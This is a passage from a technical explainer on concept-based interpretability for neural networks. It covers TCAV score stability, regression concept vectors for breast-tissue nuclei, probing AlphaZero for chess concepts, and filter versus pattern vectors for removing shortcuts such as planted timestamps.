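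Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a support vector machine on eight image networks, using 60 concept pictures and 60 random photographs per vector. They reported that FastCAV was 46 times faster on average and at most 64 times faster, although the times they list for ResNet-50, 1.1 seconds and 135 seconds, differ by a factor of about 123. For EVA-02-L/14, which has about 900,000 activations per layer, FastCAV took 6 seconds per vector and the support vector machine took 302. For another large network, the support vector machine would have needed more than four days in total, so they left out that comparison.

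FastCAV's speed came with little loss of accuracy. On the seven networks where both methods ran, their accuracies differed by at most three percentage points, and FastCAV was slightly ahead on six. The average cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. This is very high for spaces of this size, where two random directions are almost perpendicular, but it still means an angle of 26 to 36 degrees. Schmalwasser and colleagues proved that the two directions coincide only under strong assumptions, including that each group's activations spread equally in every direction.

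The methods differed more in how consistent their vectors were between runs. With 30 different reference sets, the FastCAV vectors for a concept in ResNet-50 had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with one another, compared with 0.40 for the support vector machine. In EVA-02-L/14 the figures were 0.68 and 0.22. Some of FastCAV's stability is automatic, because all 30 runs used the same concept pictures and therefore the same concept mean. A badly chosen set of concept pictures would give equally stable vectors.

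The two methods led to similar conclusions in the TCAV test. For GoogLeNet's ladybug class, both ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", and FastCAV's scores usually varied less between runs. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that stripes matter for ladybugs because many of the photographs show blades of grass. FastCAV's speed also let them track a ResNet-50 through training, computing vectors against 100 reference sets after every pass through the data. Texture concepts became easier to separate as the network's accuracy rose.

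### Why the score can stay unstable

As the vector becomes more stable, the variance of each sensitivity also falls. But the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a sign can stay unstable even when the analyst knows the sensitivity very precisely.

Suppose the sensitivity of one zebra photograph varies between runs around a long-run average, with a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of random photographs. If the average is 0.1, the sign is negative in 31% of runs with 25 random photographs but in only 2% of runs with 400. If the average is 0, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative for any N. The photograph's vote is then 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.25, the largest possible for a number between 0 and 1.

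Wenkmann and Garreau call such photographs borderline points. Testing more zebra photographs does not average out the variation in the score, because they all share one concept vector and their signs can flip together. If 30 of 50 photographs are always positive and the other 20 flip as a group, the score is either 0.6 or 1.0.

Strictly, the variance fails to fall only if the long-run sensitivity is exactly zero, which is probably rare. But a long-run sensitivity of 0.01 behaves almost the same in practice. With 400 photographs, the measured sensitivity would still be negative in 42% of runs.

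For the textures in ResNet-50, the spread of the score levelled off at a few hundredths, which would rarely change a conclusion. For the adjectives in BERT, with a trained classifier, the spread was still 0.15 to 0.19 with 300 examples, enough to change a score from 0.7 to 0.5. When the vector was a difference of means instead, the spread in the same BERT layer fell to 0.04, almost as fast as the 1/N rule predicts. Borderline points therefore can't fully explain the plateau in that layer, and noise that the classifier adds to the vector probably contributes.

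### Many vectors or one

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many random photographs as possible to get a stable vector, for example to steer a model or remove a bias. To get a stable TCAV score, they instead recommend dividing the photographs into several modest reference sets and averaging the scores from separate runs, one per set. If s runs are independent, the variance of their average is 1/s of the variance of a single run. When they divided 2,000 random photographs among more and more runs, the average score became more stable.

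In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues argue against dividing the examples, because smaller sets give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. For the photograph with a long-run sensitivity of 0.1 and a budget of 400 examples, one vector computed from all 400 gives a positive sign with probability 0.98. If the examples are split into ten sets of 40, each vector gives a positive sign with probability only 0.74, so the average vote is also about 0.74. The ideal vote is 1, because the true sign is positive. Adding more runs of 40 examples would make the average steadier, but it would still settle at 0.74.

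In this example, dividing the examples among ten vectors barely makes the vote more stable. Its standard deviation is 0.14, compared with 0.15 for one vector. Averaging helps most when the long-run sensitivity is zero, where ten vectors reduce the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.16, and least when the concept has a clear effect.

This calculation uses a separate set of concept pictures for each of the ten vectors. The usual procedure uses the same concept pictures in every run, so the 1/s rule accounts only for the variation from new random photographs, not from new striped pictures.

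### A graded vote

Schnoor and colleagues propose to compute a single vector from all the examples and to use their graded vote with it. The simple version, Φ(αS), has the same steepness α for every photograph, but the full method adjusts it to the uncertainty of each photograph's sensitivity. It divides the sensitivity S by its estimated standard deviation τ, which reflects how much S would change if the analyst drew new examples:

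t = S / τ

score = average of Φ(κt) over the photographs of the class

The number κ sets how sharply the vote switches from 0 to 1. When the vector is a difference of means, τ is easy to estimate. The analyst takes the dot product of each example picture's activations with the gradient for the zebra photograph. S is the mean of these numbers for the concept set minus their mean for the reference set, and

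τ² = (variance in the concept set) / (number of concept pictures) + (variance in the reference set) / (number of reference pictures)

So t is the statistic from Welch's t-test.

Suppose three zebra photographs have t = 0.4, −0.2 and 3, and κ is 1. Their graded votes are 0.66, 0.42 and 1.00, which average 0.69. The ordinary TCAV score is 0.67, because two of the three values of t are positive. If the analyst repeats the test with different example images and the first value becomes −0.1, its graded vote falls to 0.46 and the average falls to 0.63. The ordinary score falls to 0.33, so the analyst would now conclude that the concept works against the class.

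With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the photograph's long-run sensitivity is positive, given the measured one. This assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the analyst had no prior reason to favor any value. A smaller κ makes the votes more cautious. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the graded score has the same expected value as an average over s separate runs, so κ = 0.5 corresponds to five runs. In that case, the graded score equals the average five-run score the analyst would get by repeatedly redrawing the five small vectors while keeping their mean fixed. This removes the variation due to the particular division, so the graded score's variance can't exceed that of the five-run score. For a photograph with a long-run sensitivity of zero, the variance is about a third smaller. These guarantees hold only with the true value of τ, and an analyst has only an estimate.

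The graded vote reduces the instability at zero but does not remove it. For a photograph whose long-run sensitivity is zero, the variance of the vote is 0.25 under the original count, 0.05 with five runs, 0.03 with the matching graded vote and 0.08 with κ = 1. These variances do not fall as the number of examples grows, because dividing by τ scales the remaining noise back up to the same size.

Dividing by τ again discards the magnitude of the effect. A sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 gives t = 10 and a vote of almost exactly 1, although the effect may be far too small to matter. A vote close to 1 means that the sign is certain for this vector, so an analyst still has to look at the sensitivities to judge whether the concept matters much.

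### A test on birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested the graded vote on bird photographs labelled by species and attributes. They used ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, with a new classifier on top, and chose ten attributes and ten species. For each combination they drew the example pictures 250 times, with 40, 160 or 400 examples in total, and compared the original score, the average over five runs and the two graded versions.

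The original score varied most between draws at every budget. The graded score that matches five runs varied least, and its average stayed close to that of the five-run score. The graded vote hardly changed which concepts seemed to matter most. The matching version ranked them almost exactly as the five-run average did, and the version with κ = 1 ranked them almost exactly as the original score did.

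To judge accuracy, the researchers took the correct sign of each sensitivity from a reference vector computed with far more examples. They built this vector in two ways. One pooled all the birds with an attribute and all those without it. The other compared birds with and without the attribute within each species and then averaged over species, so that a species with many such birds could not dominate. The version with κ = 1 did best against the pooled vector, while the more cautious version did better against the species-averaged one.

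Agreement with a reference vector shows only that a small sample reproduces what a large sample would give, not that the network uses the attribute. The two reference vectors also disagreed considerably about how many sensitivities were positive. The error of some graded scores, measured against the balanced vector, rose slightly as the number of examples grew, because less noise made the systematic difference between the pooled and balanced directions easier to see. More examples make the vector more precise, but they can't correct a choice of examples that mixes the attribute with something else.

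### Which pictures stand for the concept

The choice of random photographs can change the result in the same way. In the two-unit layer with the class score 2·a2, the concept mean of (4, 1) and the reference mean of (1, 1) gave a sensitivity of 0. If the reference photographs come from another collection with a mean of (1, 3), the vector becomes (3, −2) and the sensitivity is −4. With a reference mean of (1, 0), the vector is (3, 1) and the sensitivity is 2. The sensitivity can therefore be negative, zero or positive for the same concept pictures and the same network. Drawing more photographs from any one of these collections would make the result for that collection more stable, but the results would still differ between collections.

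Schnoor and colleagues pointed out in their earlier paper that analysts choose the reference set rather arbitrarily, since any collection of inputs without the concept will do, even pure noise. They argued that someone could exploit this freedom to obtain a desired explanation. In a demonstration on ResNet-18, they decided in advance whether to push the sensitivities of three classes up or down, then adjusted the concept vector so that many sensitivities moved to the intended side of zero. This was a worst case, because they changed activations directly instead of searching for real photographs that would have the same effect. They also did not report how often such an attack succeeds. The demonstration is still a good reason to ask which reference set a published TCAV score relies on, and whether the analyst chose it before seeing the scores.

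The size of the concept set also matters, because adding random photographs doesn't reduce the noise from the concept pictures. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments on images, tables and text, the vectors generally became more stable as the number of concept examples grew. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 pictures per concept, because accuracy stayed high above that number in the three networks they checked.

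A large concept set can still represent the concept badly. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), cited by Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity when the example images come from different datasets. Rerunning the test with new samples from one dataset would not reveal this, because every sample shares that dataset's peculiarities. To find out whether a result depends on them, an analyst has to collect concept images from another source and compare the two vectors.

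## Cell nuclei in breast tissue: concepts measured on a scale

Many concepts that doctors rely on come in degrees. Pathologists who grade breast cancer with the Nottingham system look at the size, shape and texture of the cell nuclei, and give higher grades to larger nuclei. To test "large nuclei" with TCAV, an analyst would have to choose a cut-off, sort the images into two sets and ignore the differences within each set. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) avoids the cut-off by replacing the classifier with a regression. The resulting regression concept vector points in the direction in which a measured quantity increases.

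### From a measurement to a vector

The analyst needs a number for each example image, such as the average area of its nuclei. The first step is to compute the Pearson correlation ρ between this measure c and the network's output f:

ρ = average of (c − mean of c) · (f − mean of f) / (standard deviation of c × standard deviation of f)

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if two quantities rise together along a straight line, −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. This is only a preliminary check, and it doesn't involve the activations.

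The second step is a linear regression of the measure on the activations a of one layer:

c ≈ v · a + b

Least squares picks the v and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible, and v is the regression concept vector. Its quality is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of c from its mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean, and it can be negative on new images. The third step, as in TCAV, computes the conceptual sensitivity S along v. A positive S means that a small push towards larger nuclei raises the network's tumour probability for that image.

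Graziani and her co-authors wanted a summary of the sensitivities that used more than their signs, so they proposed the bidirectional relevance score:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

They then divide every concept's Br by the largest absolute value among the concepts tested, so that all scores lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two concepts both have an R² of 0.6. The first has sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3 on three images, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its Br is 1.2. The second has sensitivities of −3, −4 and −5, so its Br is −2.4. Dividing both by 2.4 gives scores of 0.5 and −1.

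### Six measures of a nucleus

The researchers trained a ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on more than 40,000 patches from lymph node slides of breast cancer patients. It labelled patches as tumour or non-tumour with about 92% accuracy. To measure the concepts, the researchers used a separate collection of slides on which people had outlined the nuclei. They cut 300 patches from the breast tissue slides in this collection and computed six averages per patch.

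Graziani and colleagues repeated the analysis 30 times and used a t-test to compare the TCAV scores with 0.5 and the Br scores with 0, at a significance level of 0.01. The table gives the p-values they reported.

| Measure | What it describes | p-value, TCAV | p-value, Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Size of the nuclei | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Eccentricity | How elongated they are | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Euler number | Number of separate parts minus number of holes | 0.01 | 1.0 |
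| Contrast | Difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Angular second moment | Uniformity of the texture | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Texture correlation | How well a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Contrast had the highest Pearson correlation with the tumour output, at 0.41. Its TCAV score was 0.75 and its Br was 0.25, so pushing towards higher contrast usually raised the tumour probability. This fits the Nottingham system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. Texture correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so pushing towards smoother texture nearly always lowered the tumour probability. The −1 means only that texture correlation was the strongest of the six measures, because the rescaling always gives one concept a Br of 1 or −1.

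The two tests gave different results for the Euler number. Its p-value for TCAV was right at the threshold, and the researchers counted it as passing, while the Br test showed no sign of an effect. The regression had failed to fit the concept, with an R² that varied widely between reruns and averaged almost zero, so the vector may have pointed in an arbitrary direction. TCAV doesn't account for the poor fit, since it can compute a derivative along any vector, whereas Br multiplies the sensitivities by R², which was near zero here. The fit was probably poor because a solid outline always has an Euler number of 1, which leaves little variation to predict.

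Br gave the more sensible result here, but only because of its quality term. An analyst could guard against bad vectors just as well by discarding those with a low R² before computing TCAV scores, and would then know whether a concept had failed because its vector was bad or because the network didn't use it.

The researchers fitted the vectors on breast tissue but measured the sensitivities on lymph node patches, even for the four concepts that passed both tests. They did not report whether the vectors also predict nuclear texture in lymph nodes.

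### Correlation without influence

Graziani and her co-authors noted that their sensitivity scores mirrored the Pearson correlations. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence for the scores, because a concept can correlate with the output without affecting it. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations in four patches are (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 4). The average nucleus area is 10 times the first activation, and the tumour score is twice the second. Area and score have a correlation of 0.8, and regressing area on the activations gives the vector (10, 0) with an R² of 1. The derivative of the score along this vector is 0, so the network encodes area perfectly but doesn't use it to compute the score. Area and score correlate only because the two units tend to be high in the same patches.

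The reverse inference also fails. A concept with a low correlation may still be encoded in the layer, contrary to what the researchers expected. A network can encode many things that don't affect its output, as the probes for verb tense showed.

### What Br leaves out

In a follow-up, *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) extended the method to several classes and wrote that Br adds information about the magnitude of a concept's influence. It adds very little, because dividing the mean by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If every sensitivity doubles, Br stays the same. A third concept in the example above, with an R² of 0.6 and sensitivities of 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011, would have a Br of 6 before rescaling. After rescaling, it would score 1 and the other two would shrink to 0.2 and −0.4, although those two have hundreds of times more influence. If the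 score is linear, every image has the same sensitivity, so the standard deviation is zero and Br is infinite, a problem that the 2020 paper acknowledges.

Br carries even less information in the layer just below the output of a two-class network. There the output probability is f = σ(w · a + b), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability, and the sensitivity works out as

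S = f(1 − f) · (w · v)

For a given concept, w · v is the same for every image, so it cancels except for its sign when the mean is divided by the standard deviation. The remaining factor, f(1 − f), doesn't depend on the concept, so all concepts have the same ratio up to its sign, and their scores otherwise differ only through R². The 2020 paper contains a test of nearly this kind, in which a network with one hidden layer classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones. R² was 0.95 for the digit's area and 0.91 for both its elongation and its perimeter, and the Br scores were −1, 0.92 and −0.92 respectively. Dividing the R² values by the largest gives 0.96 for elongation and perimeter, close to the size of their Br scores, so Br reflected little more than the fit and the sign.

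The TCAV scores in that test were 0, 1 and 0. The researchers took this to mean that only elongation was relevant according to TCAV, but a score of 0 is as far from chance as a score of 1. The 0 for area means that a push towards a larger area lowered the score for "one" on every image, so TCAV also indicates direction.

In the 2020 paper's repeat of the nucleus experiment, the two scores disagreed about the effect of nucleus area. The TCAV score was 0.34, which suggests that larger nuclei usually lower the tumour probability, while Br was 0.10, which suggests that they raise it on average. Both can be true, since a few large positive sensitivities can outweigh many small negative ones. A pathologist who expects larger nuclei to raise the tumour probability would find that Br fits this expectation and the TCAV score does not, and would need to see the whole spread of sensitivities to know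 why.

In *UBS*, Yeche, Harrison and Berthier (2019) proposed another score, intended to work better in layers with many activations and to allow comparisons between layers. They fitted regression concept vectors to radiomic features, which are hand-designed measurements of medical scans. According to the review *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), they applied the score to mammogram patches and meant it to overcome the shortcomings of both Br and TCAV.

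### More activations than patches

R² can be misleadingly high on the images used to fit the regression, just as a classifier's accuracy can be on its training pictures. If a layer has more activations than there are example images, least squares can generally fit any set of numbers exactly, including random ones, and R² on those images is 1. The effect is smaller with fewer activations, but when 64 activations predict pure noise on 300 patches, the expected R² on the fitted patches is still 64/299, or about 0.21. R² therefore means little unless the analyst computes it on images left out of the fit.

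The 2018 paper describes R² as computed over all the concept patches and doesn't mention a held-out set. An exact fit would have given the Euler number an R² of 1 as well, so the researchers probably scored some unseen patches. The 2020 paper states that R² measures prediction on unseen data. As a check, its digit experiment included a regression on random values instead of a real measure, which had an R² of zero or below.

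The follow-up also tried to improve the vectors by keeping one number per channel, either the average or the maximum over all positions, because flattening a layer's grid can produce millions of activations. Schwalbe lists this pooling among the ways later methods reduce memory use. In a late layer, R² for area, contrast, angular second moment and texture correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50 without pooling, and between 0.60 and 0.70 with the maximum. In the first layer, averaging reduced R² to 0 for all four, so pooling can also remove information about these concepts.

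Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the length of the vector, also helped:

minimise (sum of squared errors) + λ · |v|²

A larger λ keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the regression to fit noise. This penalty was tested on images of the retina in premature babies, where the concepts described the curvature, winding and width of blood vessels. For one measure of width, average pooling alone gave an R² of 0.73, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.81.

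Graziani and her colleagues also reported adjusted R², which lowers R² according to the number of activations in the regression. For contrast in the first layer, the adjustment reduced R² from 0.24 to 0.04. It is meant for R² measured on the patches used to fit the regression, where noise alone would give almost 0.24. But the paper's definition implies that 0.24 was measured on held-out patches, in which case the adjustment penalises the regression twice. On the retinal images, with roughly 2,000 examples, it changed R² by at most 0.03.

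A held-out R² of 0.5 does not establish how much the network contributed. Without pooling, R² for the four nucleus measures was already between 0.28 and 0.37 in the first layer, which does little more than detect edges and colours. R² for contrast rose only from 0.37 in that layer to 0.43 in the late layer. The researchers did not run the regression on the raw pixels, so it is unknown how much of the 0.37 the pixels alone would give.

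### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons part of their method in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. For each position, its network outputs a value (the expected result of the game) and a probability for each possible move. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned concepts that human players use.

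Chess concepts are easy to measure on a scale because programmers have already written formulas for them. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, rates a position by combining terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other factors. McGrath and colleagues used these terms and wrote 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

Each of the network's 20 blocks of layers has 16,384 activations. For each concept, the researchers fitted a linear regression to up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. They chose the penalty's strength on a second set of 30,000 positions and measured R² on a third. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a classifier and rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scores 0. They repeated this for every block at many points during a million training steps, which shows where in the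 network and when in training each concept becomes readable.

They needed baselines because a layer can't contain information about a position that was not already in the input. It can only make that information easier for a linear probe to read. The first baseline was the same regression on the raw input, which encodes the board and the seven positions before it. A probe could read the number of pieces on each side from the input and from every block, even before training, so a high R² for that concept is not evidence of what AlphaZero learned. The second baseline was a random number for each position. If a probe could predict it on held-out positions, the procedure would be at fault.

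The untrained network is a further comparison. Its activations are random combinations of the input, but there are more than twice as many activations as input values, so a probe has more features to fit with. Only the rise in R² during training is therefore evidence of learning.

By that standard, AlphaZero learned a good deal. R² for Stockfish's total score was very low early in training, began to climb after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the tenth block by 64,000 steps. R² for many other concepts started to rise around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave similar results.

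Some concepts were easiest to read in the middle of the network. For threats, R² in the trained network peaked in an early block and then dropped sharply. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or may have re-encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. An analyst who probed only the last block would have concluded that AlphaZero barely represents threats.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the regression differed most from Stockfish's total score. In all 12 where the regression favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such exchanges to its search, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate them. An R² below 1 can therefore mean that the network and the formula evaluate the same position differently. It can also occur because the regression's penalty allows only a few weights, which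 makes a concept spread over many squares harder to predict. McGrath and colleagues say that no value of R² marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

### From encoded to used in chess

These probes don't show that AlphaZero uses the concepts. The researchers say that their method measures correlation, not causation, and that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. Intervening is difficult because chess concepts are hard to change separately. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly could put the network into states that never occur in play.

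To relate concepts to the output, they predicted the network's value from the concept measures themselves:

value ≈ tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept measures for one position, w holds one weight per concept, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When c contained only differences in piece counts, the weights settled near the pieces' conventional values after 128,000 training steps. With the broader Stockfish terms, the weight on material grew first, at 16,000 steps, and the weights on king safety, threats and mobility grew from 32,000 steps.

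McGrath and colleagues describe these concepts as being used from those steps on. However, the regression doesn't involve the activations, so it is a version of the Pearson check with several concepts at once. It shows that material predicts AlphaZero's evaluation, which makes it plausible that the network relies on something like material, but it doesn't show that the direction found by the probe affects the evaluation. Taking the directional derivative along that direction, as in the nucleus experiment, would have been one way to test this.

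### Concept vectors in training

Later work has used concepts to train networks as well as to analyse them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* started from human formulas, while *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for AlphaZero concepts that have no formula. Without a human measure to regress on, the 2023 paper could not use R² to test quality. It instead kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI agent, and then had four leading grandmasters study example positions for them. Teaching tests whether a concept carries information that helps a player, which is a stricter requirement than being readable from the activations.

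*In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses concept vectors, including regression vectors, in training. It penalises activations that lie far from the space spanned by the chosen vectors. The distance is based on the cosine between the activations and their nearest point in that space. With the single vector (1, 0) and activations (3, 4), the nearest point is (3, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the penalty is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Shrinking all the activations towards zero would reduce an ordinary distance, but it doesn't change the cosine.

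The penalty encourages a layer to encode the concepts and little else. If it were strong enough to remove everything outside the concept space, the later layers would receive only the concepts. But if a concept vector also encoded a distractor, the distractor would reach the later layers too. A high R² would not rule this out if the distractor and the concept rose and fell together in the example images.

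## Planted marks and concepts that occur together

A concept vector can separate its examples without error and stay the same across reruns, yet still point in the wrong direction. To check this, a researcher has to know the correct direction in advance. One way to find it is to plant a mark in some images, such as a date stamp on photographs of skin, and record how the activations change. The classifier weights that TCAV uses do poorly on such tests. The simplest replacement does better, but it fails when two concepts often occur in the same images.

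### Filter and pattern

This problem first came up in brain research, where Haufe and colleagues (2014) warned that the weights of a linear classifier trained on brain recordings mix the signal of interest with anything else that helps tell the recordings apart. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues applied this warning to concept vectors. They call the classifier's weights the "filter" and the direction in which the concept moves the activations the "pattern".

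Four images are enough to show the difference. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to the activations of a two-unit layer, and an unrelated bright background, the distractor, adds (1, 1).

| Image | Activations | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bright background only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

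The pattern is (1, 0), but no threshold along it separates the striped images from the others, because "stripes only" and "bright background only" both have the value 1 in that direction. Along (1, −1), a threshold of 0.5 separates the two groups perfectly and the gap between them is widest, so a classifier will return (1, −1). The second weight is negative even though stripes don't change the second unit, because that unit tracks the background and subtracting it cancels the background's effect on the first unit.

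Now let the class score be a2, the activation of the second unit. Adding stripes to any image leaves the score unchanged, so the true effect of the concept is 0. The derivative along (1, −1) is −1 for every image, so the TCAV score would be 0 and an analyst would conclude that stripes always count against the class. The derivative along the difference of means, (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0), is 0, which is correct.

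In the first section, a classifier's vector tilted because of where a few outermost examples happened to lie. Here the tilt is systematic, and more examples would only make it more certain. Its size depends on the distractor's direction and on the other noise in the layer. Pahde and colleagues worked this out for a concept that moves activations along (1, 0), a distractor with variance 1 along (sin τ, cos τ), and further random noise of variance σ² on each unit. Every vector of the form (1, w) puts the same distance between the averages of the two groups, so the classifier does best with the w that makes the projections least spread out:

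w = −sin τ · cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

For a distractor at 45 degrees, w is −0.1 when the variance of the other noise, σ², is 4.5. It is −0.5 when σ² is 0.5, and it approaches −1 as σ² approaches 0. If the distractor affects only the second unit (τ = 0), w is 0 and the classifier finds the right direction. The filter is therefore most misleading when a strong distractor shares units with the concept.

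To find the pattern, the analyst turns the regression round. A filter comes from predicting the concept label t from all the activations at once. The pattern comes from predicting each activation from the label:

p = cov(a, t) / var(t), computed separately for each unit

A distractor that is equally common in both sets has no covariance with the label, so it drops out apart from sampling noise. With yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the difference of means. The formula also works when the label t is a measurement, such as the area of a nucleus. The regression concept vectors for breast tissue predict the measurement from the activations, so they are filters and have the same weakness as other filters.

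Filters can also point in the wrong direction when units have different scales. Suppose the concept moves activations along (1, 1), and a classifier has found that direction. If the first unit's values become ten times larger, the concept moves activations along (10, 1). An unpenalised logistic regression now needs only a tenth of the weight on that unit, so it returns (0.1, 1), and the cosine between the two directions is about 0.2. The pattern scales with the unit, so it still matches the concept's direction.

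The pattern is a worse detector than the filter, as the table shows. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present and patterns for measuring or changing its effect. Adding a threshold still turns the pattern into a classifier, and Schnoor and colleagues derived formulas that predict the classifier's accuracy from the means and covariances of the layer's activations.

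### Planted marks in three networks

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted marks in two medical datasets. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma photographs in ISIC2019, a collection of about 25,000 images of skin lesions. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's bone age, they brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. A third dataset, built from computer-generated birds, had ten classes that each depended on exactly one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape. All other parts were random, so a network could succeed only by using that part. They trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 image classifiers on each dataset.

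Each test image had two versions, one with the mark and one without, and the difference between their activations served as the true direction for that image. Alignment was the average cosine similarity between the concept vector and these true directions. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern vector aligned better than the weights of a support vector machine, although the support vector machine separated the images better. Rescaling the units first improved the alignment of the classifier's weights, but the pattern vector still aligned better.

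This yardstick favors the pattern vector, because the average of the paired differences over all images is the mean activation with the mark minus the mean activation without it, which is itself a difference of means. The comparison is still fair, since an analyst who asks what happens when the concept appears wants exactly this direction. But given this advantage, the results on downstream uses are more informative than the cosines.

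One of those uses is the TCAV score. In the bird experiment, the network must rely on the class-defining part, so the score should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues reported its distance from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the average distance over the ten classes reached this maximum for the pattern vectors but not for the classifiers' vectors. For one wing concept in VGG16, noise from irrelevant regions of the image outweighed the wing's positive contribution and made the overall sensitivity negative. In ResNet18, every vector reached the maximum, apparently because that network's last layer spreads its sensitivity over the whole image, which leaves less room for noise from irrelevant regions.

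The bird test uses the distance from 0.5, which ignores the sign, so a vector for which the part always lowered the class score would do as well as a correct one. The test also doesn't check for false alarms, because the network uses every concept in it, and a method that found an effect everywhere would get a perfect score. The evidence on false alarms comes from a two-unit simulation in which the classifier ignores the concept by design. In that simulation, the sensitivity along the pattern vector was 0 at every distractor angle, while the sensitivity along the support vector machine's weights changed with the angle.

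### Removing a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training images for the wrong reason, as the timestamp does for melanoma. One method for removing a shortcut, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), trains the network a little longer with an added penalty, the squared sensitivity (∇h(a) · v)² along the shortcut's concept vector.

A wrong vector can make the penalty useless. In the four-image example, if the class score is a1 + a2 and stripes are the shortcut, adding stripes raises the score by 1. The derivative along the pattern (1, 0) is 1, so the penalty pushes the network to change, but the derivative along the filter (1, −1) is 0, so the penalty is already zero and the network keeps its shortcut.

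The table shows accuracy before and after this correction on test images that all carry the planted mark. The last column instead shows accuracy on unmarked images, before the correction and after correction with the pattern vector.

| Network | Planted mark | No correction | Support vector machine | Pattern vector | Unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 36% | 69% | 82%, then 80% |
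| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% | 78%, then 78% |
| ResNet18 | Timestamp | 54% | 59% | 73% | 84%, then 76% |
| ResNet18 | Brightness | 48% | 73% | 67% | 76%, then 75% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 54% | 61% | 87%, then 86% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 50% | 61% | 79%, then 74% |

The pattern vector performed better in five of the six cases, though sometimes only slightly, and it never restored accuracy to the level for unmarked images. In ResNet18, it raised accuracy by 19 points on timestamped images but lowered it by 8 points on clean ones. It performed worse only for the brightness direction in ResNet18, which the researchers suspect overlaps with other signals that the network needs.

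The same method had little effect on marks that occur naturally in ISIC2019. With band-aids pasted onto every test photograph, the pattern vector raised VGG16's accuracy from 75% to 79%, and the support vector machine's raised it to 78%. ResNet18 stayed at 79% with every vector, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 82% to 79%. These networks had relied little on band-aids, so the method had little to correct. The test is also rough, because software automatically located the band-aids in other photographs and cut them out.

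Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five ways to correct a network that has learned a shortcut. Two of them use concept vectors: RR-ClArC, and a related method that takes less compute and projects the shortcut's direction out of the activations. Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard by using few images and a shortcut that matched the label in almost all training and validation images. Methods based on explanations generally beat the two that were not, but the most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data and needs no concept vector.

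Delzer and Bender compared whole correction methods, so their ranking doesn't settle whether a pattern is a better vector than a filter. Computing either vector requires labels for which images contain the shortcut, and in their experiments automatic labelling worked poorly when the exceptions were very rare. The validation images also contained too few exceptions to choose settings reliably. This matters for RR-ClArC because its penalty weight is such a setting, and the weights that Pahde and colleagues selected on their validation images ranged from 100,000 to 5 billion.

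### When the distractor is a concept

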